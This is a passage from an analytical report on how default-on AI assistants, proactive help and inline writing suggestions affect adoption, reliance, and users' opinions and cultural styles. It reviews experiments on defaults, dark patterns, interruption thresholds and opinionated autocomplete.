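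Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for bias. One of these, trim and fill, uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate what the missing studies would have found. It suggested that the missing studies of defaults had larger effects than the published ones, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues used the same method on nudges in general, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.08, so the method can detect bias when it exists. But it is still a fairly crude check when results vary as much as these do.

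Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately, but they did analyse nudges that change the structure of a decision, a category that includes defaults and other changes to the options. The average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after correction, with an interval from 0 to 0.43 around the corrected figure. The average based on the most precise estimates was 0.23.

The very low corrected estimates may be implausible. Maier and colleagues' model put the average effect of nudges about money at zero, with no variation between them. Simmons and colleagues point out that this would mean the default in a car insurance policy makes no difference to what people buy, and they find it easier to believe that the correction is wrong. They also suggest that publication bias may work in the opposite direction for defaults, since few researchers would bother to study an effect that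 everyone already expects.

It seems safe to accept that defaults work and that their effect is often large, but the 27-point figure does not predict the effect of any particular feature. Defaults also last. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, note that the effect of home energy reports fades by 10% to 20% a year once the reports stop, whereas a default needs no repetition.

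The strength of defaults helps explain why makers of office software don't simply announce a new assistant and wait for people to use it. An email telling employees about Copilot resembles the letters that nudge units sent, which raised uptake by one or two percentage points. A default might raise it by twenty or thirty. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different populations and choices, but the gap is large enough to matter to a product manager with an adoption target.

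### An experiment with search engines

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran the closest thing to an experiment on default assistants. They studied why Google has about 90% of the web search market. People may think Google is better, may never have tried anything else, may find switching a nuisance, or may never think about switching.

In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American adults who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups and followed them for two months.

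| Group | What participants did | Bing's share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read instructions about bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
| Active choice | Said which search engine they wanted as their default, then followed instructions for setting it | 2.5% in the last week |
| Switch bonus | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then made an active choice | 22% in the last week |
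| Default change | Received an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then heard nothing more about it | About 40% from the fourth week |

The active choice removed both the effort of switching and the need to remember to do it. If those had been holding people back, many should have left Google. Only 1.2% chose Bing (1.1% in the version of the paper that Allcott and colleagues circulated in 2025), so most Google users want Google even when made to think about it.

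The people in the switch bonus group faced the same choice after two weeks of using Bing. Among those offered $10, 58% switched to Bing, and 33% of the switchers chose to stay. They also rated Bing higher, closing about a third of the gap they had originally seen between it and Google. Since they differed from the active choice group only in having used Bing, Allcott and colleagues attribute the difference to learning.

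In the default change group, 81% took the $10, and nobody reminded them to change back. Of those who complied, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who had stayed why, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. By that reckoning, roughly one in five of those who changed their default were still using Bing two months later purely through inertia, and a log of their searches would not have distinguished them from people who had come to like it.

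The gap between 40% and 22% is not a clean measure of inattention, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one, and they had less time to learn about Bing. To deal with this, Allcott and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to all the groups together. In the model, the long-run share of users who have left the default is

s = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the setting, Δ is how much better the alternative seems than the default, and σ is the cost of switching, which the factor (1 − δ) spreads over future use. S is the share of attentive people whose personal taste for the default is too weak to keep them from switching. Trying the alternative changes Δ, an active choice removes σ and φ, and the payments measure how strong people's preferences are. The estimated switching cost was negligible, but 34% of users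 never paid attention to the setting.

In this experiment, the effort of changing the default was hardly the problem. A third of people would have kept it however few clicks the change took, because they never thought about changing it. This matters for software makers' favourite defence, that users can turn a feature off in a few clicks, because that defence addresses effort but not attention.

Allcott and colleagues also used the model to compare policies. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points but leave users an average of $73 a year worse off, since many would stay with an engine they liked less. If browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose after some time, Google would lose 15 points of market share and users would on average be no worse off. The equivalent for an assistant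 would be a trial period, after which the software asks users whether they want to keep it.

Among participants who were paid to try Bing and stayed with it after making an active choice, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues can treat these answers alike because both raise the perceived value of Bing. The difference matters for autonomy and dependence, however, because discovering that a tool is good corrects a mistake, while growing used to it might only mean that the old way now feels awkward. The researchers consider a version of the model in which people come to value Google less because they have lost the habit of using it.

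The experiment differs from an assistant's rollout in three ways. Participants knew about the change because they had agreed to it and were paid for it, whereas many office workers will not have read any notice. Participants also used their own computers, so the researchers think the experiment may understate the effort of switching when an institution sets the default. Finally, people who search the web must use some search engine, but they can leave an assistant switched on and ignore it.

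### A small model of inertia

A simpler model, made up for illustration, shows how inattention alone can leave more employees with an assistant turned on under opt-out than under opt-in. Suppose a share *p* of employees want an assistant and the rest do not. Each month, a fraction *a* of those who have not yet noticed the setting notice it and immediately set it as they like. Nobody changes their mind.

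Let p be the share of people who want the assistant, and a the chance that someone who hasn't noticed the setting notices it in a given month. Under opt-out, everyone starts with the assistant on, and those who don't want it turn it off once they notice the setting. After t months, the share with it on is p + (1 − p)(1 − a)^t. Under opt-in, everyone starts with it off, and those who want it turn it on once they notice the setting, so the share is p(1 − (1 − a)^t). The difference between the two designs is (1 − a)^t, the share of people who have yet to notice the setting, and it doesn't depend on how many people want the assistant.

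With p = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the shares change as follows. The last column uses Allcott and colleagues' estimate that 34% of people never notice, and applies the monthly rate to the rest.

| Months | On under opt-out | On under opt-in | Gap | Gap if 34% never notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 3% | 90 points | 93 points |
| 6 | 67% | 14% | 53 points | 69 points |
| 12 | 50% | 22% | 28 points | 53 points |
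| 24 | 36% | 28% | 8 points | 39 points |

After six months, two-thirds of employees at the company that chose opt-out have kept the assistant, but more than half of them do not want it. At the company that chose opt-in, over half of the employees who would like the assistant have yet to turn it on. Neither company's adoption rate is close to the 30% of employees who actually want the assistant, so an honest manager could draw the wrong conclusion from either.

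The model leaves out learning. If some people come to like the assistant because it was on, p rises under opt-out, and the gap will not close even when everyone has noticed the setting. The model also uses having the assistant on as its outcome, but people can leave it on without relying on it, for example if they never read its summaries.

### Experiments on deceptive patterns

Many deceptive patterns work on people who are trying to refuse, unlike defaults, which take effect when people do nothing. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well deceptive patterns work. In their first experiment, 1,963 American adults answered questions about privacy and were then offered a data protection plan that was free for six months and billed monthly after that. Participants learned only at the end that the plan was fictitious.

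People in the control group could accept or decline with a single click, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild deceptive patterns. Their choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and to refuse they had to declare that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. A third group also saw screens of information about identity theft, each with a countdown before it could be skipped, and a confusingly worded final question. Acceptance reached 41.9%. More people abandoned the survey in this group, but acceptance is still about 37% if they are counted as refusals.

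The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version more than doubled sign-ups without that backlash and worked especially well on participants with less education. A company that tracks complaints would therefore learn about the aggressive tactics but might not learn about the mild ones. In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested patterns separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective.

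Researchers have used cookie banners to test obstruction on real websites. Midas Nouwens and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), showed 40 people different banners as they browsed. Moving the "reject" button from the first screen to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference. The sample was small, but each person saw many banners, and the result fits with later work. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin used a browser extension to vary banners at random. They found that hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose, while changing the banner's appearance had a smaller effect.

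Christine Utz and colleagues tested defaults and layout in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if each purpose had its own box and none were ticked in advance. That figure partly reflects inertia, which favours privacy when boxes start unticked, because ticking several boxes is a chore and most visitors just want to read the page. It therefore doesn't measure how many people are content with cookies.

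Designs that push people to agree can have little effect when most people would agree anyway. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), Paul Graßl and colleagues found that most of their 228 participants agreed to every request whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment with 255 people, they made refusal the default or the easier option, and many more people refused. In both experiments, participants who had to take extra steps to reach the privacy-friendly or the privacy-unfriendly option reported feeling more in control. A settings menu with several layers may likewise make employees feel they have a lot of control over the software while keeping them from using that control.

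## Does help that arrives unasked make people rely on it more?

An assistant that is switched on may still do nothing until someone calls it, so makers who want it to do more have to decide when it should step in. None of the experiments on search engines and cookie banners tested this kind of initiative. Researchers have found evidence both that people resent and avoid help they didn't ask for and that they take it because it is there.

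### A rule for when to interrupt

The usual starting point is a rule from Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft built on top of Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut used the email's wording to estimate how likely they were to want their calendar. If the estimate was high enough, the program opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct.

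There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Two differences between these numbers settle the matter. B is the benefit of acting when she wants help, compared with leaving her to do the job herself. C is the cost of acting when she doesn't want help, compared with leaving her alone. If p is the probability that she wants help, acting brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × C. The two are equal at

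p* = C / (C + B),

and the software should act only when p is higher than this.

Suppose an unwanted suggestion does a writer 3 units of harm, by breaking her concentration and making her close a window, and a wanted one does her 1 unit of good. The software should then offer help only if it is at least 75% likely that she wants it. Horvitz points out that this threshold rises when she is concentrating deeply on another task and falls when she has a bigger screen, because the help covers less of what she is looking at.

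Suppose the maker also counts 2 units of value for itself every time the assistant acts, perhaps because each appearance adds to the usage figures. Wanted help is now worth 1 + 2 = 3 to the maker, and the net loss from unwanted help is only 3 − 2 = 1, so the threshold falls to 1/4. When p is between 25% and 75%, interrupting benefits the maker but not the writer. If V is the value the maker puts on each use, the threshold is (C − V) / (C + B). Once V reaches C, the assistant should always act by the maker's calculation, however unlikely it is that anyone wants help.

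The threshold depends on what the maker counts as a use. If it counted only the help that people wanted, the threshold in the example would be 3/6, or 50%. A team could therefore make its product less intrusive just by changing its adoption metric from "suggestions shown" to "suggestions kept". Horvitz's design, LookOut, left the maker's interests out of the calculation. It came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

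The software can also ask first. A question usually bothers an uninterested user less than an action would, but it also helps an interested user less, because she has to answer it before she gets anything. If a question is worth −0.5 to an uninterested user and 0.8 to an interested one, the software should do nothing when the chance that the user is interested is below about 38%, ask when it is between 38% and 93%, and act without asking when it is above 93%.

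Two years before Horvitz's paper, Microsoft added the Office Assistant, an animated paperclip, to Office 97. It popped up to offer help with letters that people were already writing on their own. Many users hated it, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and asking people when they want help may not improve that estimate. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the reasons people gave for wanting an AI draft with the choices they made in hypothetical situations. Participants ranked urgency as most important, but it hardly affected their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the text would take to write. Systems that followed people's stated priorities predicted their choices less accurately than systems that did not use those priorities.

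### Imagined interruptions

Horvitz treats unwanted help as a distraction, but it may also be insulting. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, took this idea from research on colleagues, which finds that people can see unrequested help as a sign that someone thinks they are incompetent.

In the first experiment, 761 American full-time workers imagined preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that a message had popped up offering it. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how much the helper made them doubt their competence, which the researchers call self-threat, and how likely they were to use the technology in future.

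Participants found unasked help more threatening than help they had asked for, but the difference was much larger when the help came from Taylor, a human colleague, than when it came from ChatGPT. The average threat score rose from 1.83 to 2.83 for Taylor and from 2.37 to 2.70 for ChatGPT, which was already the more threatening of the two when participants had asked for help. The average rating for future use of ChatGPT was 66 among those who had asked and 57 among those who hadn't.

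The second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether it helps if the assistant asks first. An invented PowerPoint add-on either waited for a request, offered help, or produced a draft without asking. Workers found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening than requested help, and offering help did no better than producing a draft unasked. If anything, average intended use was lower for the offer (52) than for the unrequested draft (56), while requested help averaged 59.

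This result may not count against asking first, because the two unasked versions also differed in how much work they left to the worker. The add-on that went ahead had already made a draft from her data, while the one that offered help still needed her to upload the data. A fairer test would have both add-ons prepare the same draft, with the second showing it only after she clicks "yes".

The evidence that threat lowers intended use is also indirect. Harari and Amir estimated how much unasked help raised threat and how strongly threat was associated with lower intended use, then combined the two estimates. But people who dislike AI may well report more threat and lower intended use for that reason alone, and randomly assigning people to scenarios doesn't rule this out.

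Most importantly, the workers were imagining the task and had no real presentation to finish. They saw no draft, so they could not find out whether it was good, and they lost nothing by refusing it. A worker who resents the pop-up in an imagined scenario may be glad of it when a real deadline is close. Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than use. Imagined scenarios are reasonable evidence of how an interruption feels, but they are a weak guide to what people will do about it.

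### A trial that made people ask

For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as the British government's nudge unit, gave 3,793 British and American adults questions that tend to bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with "Pip", a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. A third was the "Shown" group, and a fourth got a version of Pip that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

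| Bias | Measure | No AI | Click to open | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription after the addition of a pointless third option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points |
| Sunk cost | Extra people keeping an inferior room because they had already paid $300 and not $30 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people abandoning the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points |
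| Anchoring | Shift in the median guess at daily US births when a random number rose from 100 to 50,000 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Pip made people in the Shown group less prone to three of the biases and more prone to the fourth. In the decoy question, it correctly explained that the third option was there to push people towards the expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription anyway. A better model might not make that mistake, but it is more interesting that participants followed Pip both when its advice was sound and when it contradicted itself.

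In the click-to-open group, only the changes for the decoy and anchoring were statistically significant. Anyone who never opened Pip would reduce the measured effects, so the smaller effects don't necessarily mean that people trust advice less when they have sought it out. The reflective version had no clear effect on any of the four biases, but it made people more consistent on a fifth question, about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five.

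BIT's summary describes the Shown group as seeing AI advice by default. According to the detailed method, however, participants in this group had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer each question, whereas people are free to ignore a default. The closest office equivalent would be a word processor that blocked saving until the author had consulted the assistant. The trial is therefore better evidence about compulsory use than about defaults.

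People did not like the AI help. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 83% with the optional chatbot, 70% in the Shown group and 65% in the reflective group. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, which probably frustrated people doing a short paid survey. Those who finished were younger than those who dropped out and less likely to have a job. BIT calculated that if the dropouts had been as different as possible from those who stayed, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse.

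When BIT took Pip away and asked two similar questions, a few minutes of forced advice had made no measurable difference between the groups' answers.

### Two weeks without AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are much closer to a default assistant. These AI-written summaries appear on the results page, usually above the links, whether or not the searcher wants one. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested what happens when the summaries are removed. In January 2026, they recruited Americans who searched with Google in Chrome and had them install a browser extension. The study had 1,065 participants, each taking part for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 kept Google as it was, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, for all their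 searches.

About 42% of searches triggered an Overview, or would have without the extension. In the April 2026 draft of the paper, people clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search when the Overview was there and 0.61 times when the extension had removed it, so Overviews cut clicks by 38%. Overviews also raised the share of searches with no click to an outside site from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

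The researchers revised the paper on June 17, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and the effects grew slightly, to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click. The same figures appear in the abstract of a July seminar by Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The rates of 0.38 and 0.61 clicks come from the April draft, so the later percentages can't be calculated from them.

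Losing the Overviews did not change how often people searched. After the two weeks, both groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. More than 95% of each group either noticed no change to Google or were unsure whether there had been one.

Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors away from websites without improving the experience of searching. That may understate the benefit of Overviews. The average person in the study would have seen about 40 of them in two weeks. Saving a few seconds each time is a real benefit, but it is unlikely to change a rating on a five-point satisfaction scale, especially among people who never noticed that anything was missing. The survey also didn't test whether people found the right answers.

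People relied on the summaries in place of pages they would otherwise have opened, and could not later recall deciding to do so. When the summaries disappeared, similar people went back to opening pages and were just as satisfied. They showed no sign of dependence, at least for a skill as undemanding as clicking on a link.

The summary's position seems to have mattered. Removing the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it was at the top of the page, but made no difference when it was lower down. Position may not be the cause, though, because Google chooses it and may put summaries at the top for questions that a paragraph can answer. Even so, the finding suggests that the effect of offering help unasked is hard to separate in practice from the effect of making it visible, since an unrequested summary that people have to scroll to find may have little effect on them.

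### Programmers, puzzles and a tutor

A search lasts seconds, but other experiments have tested unasked help in longer tasks, where an interruption can do more damage. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) gave 18 programmers three half-hour coding tasks, each with a different version of an assistant. One version mostly responded to requests. The other two monitored the programmer's activity and intervened when, for example, she ran her program or finished a block of code. One of these also had its own cursor, which showed where in the code the assistant was working.

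The assistants stepped in 398 times. The programmers took up the help 53.3% of the time and ignored or missed it 34.7% of the time. The other 12.1% of the time, they stopped to look, found the help useless, and dismissed or undid it. If we assume that programmers wanted the help only when they took it up, then by Horvitz's rule, interrupting at this rate is worthwhile only if the average harm from unwanted help is less than about 1.14 times the average benefit from wanted help.

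Programmers spent about 19 seconds making sense of each contribution when the assistant acted unasked, compared with 35 when it waited to be asked, but they did not finish the tasks any sooner. They also rated the unasked versions as more disruptive, at 4.6 out of 7 without the visible cursor and 3.8 with it, compared with 1.6 for the version that waited.

Half of the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code and reviewed it themselves. Some liked this, while others complained that the code no longer felt like theirs or that they didn't understand it. The study had 18 participants and used small exercises, so it can't establish how common either reaction is. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current coding models, so an assistant built today would probably make better suggestions.

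A better model would not necessarily time its suggestions well. Pu and colleagues found that programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to be left alone, although the researchers had expected a pause to be a good moment to help. The best moments were natural breaks, such as after running the program. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a five-day field study with 229 interventions. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived when they were committing finished code, and this rate did not decline over the five days. When they had just declined an AI edit, they engaged with 31% of the suggestions that followed and dismissed 62%.

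In these studies, the designers chose when help arrived, but Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) let users choose in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*. Their 66 participants solved puzzles by sliding cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. A third had no help, and another third could press a button to have the computer make some moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle so that the computer would take over if they did nothing for, say, ten seconds.

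The timer did not increase reliance. The AI helped in 75 of 109 puzzles with the timer and 77 of 110 with the button, and made a similar number of moves when it did. People with the timer nevertheless had a higher opinion of the AI. Perhaps they didn't take its help as a comment on their ability, since they had arranged it themselves.

Each puzzle in this experiment came with $3, which shrank by a cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made. Whatever was left counted towards the participant's bonus. People with no AI got just as far with the puzzles as those with the timer and kept more of their money, though the difference in money was barely significant. The help therefore seems to have cost the timer group more than it saved them, which would be a mild case of overreliance. Those with the button also tended to keep less money than those without AI, so any overreliance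 was not due to the timer alone.

A tutoring experiment gives the clearest evidence that unasked help raises use. In *Should AI Ask First?* (Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues, 2026), 81 people learned about Bayes' theorem from a 14-minute video with an AI mentor beside it. The mentor only answered questions for some learners, while for the others it also posed short prompts at points such as the start of a new chapter, unless the learner had just been talking to it.

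Learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the mentor that prompted them and 2.9 with the one that waited. A conversation that the software starts is bound to contain more messages, so a better measure is the share of people who never interacted, which was 8.1% with prompts and 31.8% without. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, adds that the prompted learners attempted more answers and covered more topics.

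Learners whose mentor offered help unasked did not learn measurably more than those whose mentor waited. Both groups improved, and the learners whose mentor waited did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also felt they had more choice and control. The designers had good reason to offer help unasked, since students who need help often fail to ask for it, and one short lesson may be too little for the benefit to appear.

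### Resistance and quiet uptake

Harari and Amir's scenarios, in which workers were resentful, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which searchers were content, measured different things, so their findings need not conflict. Most of the evidence that people resist unrequested help concerns their feelings and intentions, whereas the evidence that they use it comes from their behaviour. Behaviour should count for more in judging whether defaults raise use, which is the first step in the argument against them.

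The kind of help also differed. People objected to a message that interrupted their work and implied they were struggling, but accepted a summary that appeared where they were already looking and required no response. Agarwal and Sen's third group, whose searches all went to AI Mode, suggests that the same population can both resist help and accept it. People in this group were much more likely to uninstall the extension, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who stayed were less satisfied than people with ordinary Google, yet they clicked through to websites even less often. So many people left that the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that people resist a large, obvious change and accept a small one.

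Office software contains both kinds of help. The Copilot button floating over a spreadsheet resembles the pop-up, and it drew complaints. A summary at the top of an email thread, or grey text that finishes a sentence, is more like an AI Overview. If that comparison holds, the features that attract the most criticism may not be the ones that change behaviour most. In that case, a company that responds to complaints by making its assistant less obtrusive could increase reliance on it.

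Unasked help could also lead people to wait for it, a kind of reliance that on-demand help can't create. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied an assistant that steps in when it detects that someone may need support. A substantial majority of participants (22) preferred the software to take the initiative. Some of their accounts suggested that users might put off acting or deciding in the hope that help would come, which would work against the purpose of a productivity tool. This concern comes from interviews and is not a measured effect.

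People can resent an assistant and still rely on it. The programmers in Pu and colleagues' study found the unasked help disruptive but still took it up more than half the time. One said such automation made him extremely uncomfortable because the code was not his own, but also that he would love to have an assistant like it at home.

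## Do AI suggestions change what people write and think?

Text that an AI suggests unasked has a topic, a tone and sometimes an opinion, and a writer can absorb these even if she deletes the words. Researchers have mostly studied this with inline suggestions, the grey text that appears at the cursor in programs such as Gmail and Google Docs when someone stops typing.

### Reading in place of thinking

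People often pause while typing to work out what to say next. An inline suggestion appears during that pause with a finished phrase. Accepting it takes one press of the Tab key, and refusing it takes no more physical effort. But writers usually have to read the phrase to decide, and by then it may have displaced the one they were forming.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people right after they had written a short opinion piece with such an assistant. The interviewers replayed each session to help them remember it. One participant complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", and started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others liked the help, and two gradually stopped reading suggestions to the end before accepting them.

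The researchers call this "reactive writing". The writer considers whether she agrees with the suggested sentence instead of working out her own view. If she sees nothing wrong with it, she keeps it and adds her own examples and phrasing, but the underlying idea usually stays the same. Some people who disagreed with a suggestion used their next sentence to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

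Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two of the roughly four minutes they spent writing, so much of the time they saved on typing presumably went into reading them.

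### An assistant with an opinion

Those logs came from the experiment that started this line of research. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

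Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the assistant whose suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistants seem to have changed what participants wrote more than what they believed, shifting their writing by about half a standard deviation and their reported opinions by only about a fifth of one.

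Haste explains part of the effect on writing. On a scale from −1 (wholly critical) to 1 (wholly favourable), posts written in less than 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the view in the assistant's suggestions. Posts written in four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, still moved 0.20 points.

Few participants noticed any of this. Among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, 30% recognised that its suggestions were one-sided, more than half called them balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

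When a writer argued strongly against the opinion the assistant was meant to promote, GPT-3 tended to suggest text that agreed with her, so the researchers inserted a hidden prompt stating the intended opinion just before her latest sentence. Ordinary autocomplete presumably has no such prompt, so it may be more likely to strengthen a writer's existing view than to change it.

### Why warnings failed

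Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, by which time the writing could have affected their memory of those opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, have since published two more experiments in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

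In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began, and some wrote unaided. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

The list matters as a comparison because a good argument ought to change people's minds. If the suggestions had worked only by informing people, the list should have worked just as well. People may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. But even then, presenting the arguments as suggestions changed more minds than the arguments did on their own.

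Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. Still, those who rejected every sentence that argued for testing were probably already more sceptical of it, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received slanted suggestions, this time from GPT-4, shifted towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group did not. Most people again thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced by them.

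Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings do work in some other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed fewer incorrect recommendations in a medical task when the researchers stressed how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were warned that its training data leaned towards the opposing party.

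In both of those experiments, people were judging something an AI had presented to them. But a writer who accepts half a sentence from an AI and finishes it herself may no longer think of it as the AI's, so a general warning gives her little reason to be suspicious of it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside the biased suggestion to have any effect.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

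Makers of office software have no obvious reason to slant their assistants' suggestions on topics such as fracking, so the effects of suggestions that no one has deliberately slanted also matter. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had not been instructed to favour any culture.

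The first food the AI suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions, but sushi appeared in three of the 36 essays Indians wrote about food with AI and in none of the 24 they wrote without it. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI also tended to include details of worship and ritual, while those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe almost any festival.

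The researchers measured similarity by converting each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the embeddings. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, where 1 means identical. With AI, Indians' essays shifted further towards those of unaided Americans (effect size d = 0.22) than Americans' essays did towards those of unaided Indians (d = 0.12).

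The leave request did not involve festivals or food, but a simple statistical model still identified the writer's country correctly for 82.9% of emails written without AI suggestions. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%. Labelling every writer Indian would have been 55% accurate, because 36 of the 65 writers who had suggestions were Indian. The aided emails therefore gave the model very little information about the writer's country.

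The samples were small, and the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though the same few dozen people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

Participants accepted 12.3% of the suggestions, but accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's. A company could therefore accurately report that users reject about seven in eight suggestions even if about half of their text comes from its software.

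AI suggestions can pull writers away from Western styles as well as towards them. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) tested explicit drafts and indirect ones, which leave more for the reader to infer. The explicit drafts shifted Japanese writers away from their usual style, and the indirect drafts shifted Americans away from theirs just as much. People seem to drift towards whatever style the software offers.

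### Ordinary assistants and real products

There is less evidence from products in real use. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where a petition website had introduced an AI writing tool with countries where it had not. Petitions became 23% more similar to one another. This figure covers all petitions, including any by people who didn't use the tool, so it measures the effect of making the tool available.

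An older test found no such change. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study Implications of Google Smart Compose* (2024) reports that 119 people wrote for up to 25 minutes about whether success depends more on hard work or luck. Those using Smart Compose, Google's inline suggestions, produced texts of the same length, structure and complexity as those without it. But these measures don't show whether the suggestions changed the writers' arguments.

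Gmail's drafting tool can now match the tone of a user's earlier emails, according to Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026). That may slow the convergence in style, though it will work less well for people whose earlier emails were mostly AI drafts.

AI drafts can also change how a writer's opinions come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then edited an AI version until it reflected their view. The drafts came from 2025 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, with no added slant. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

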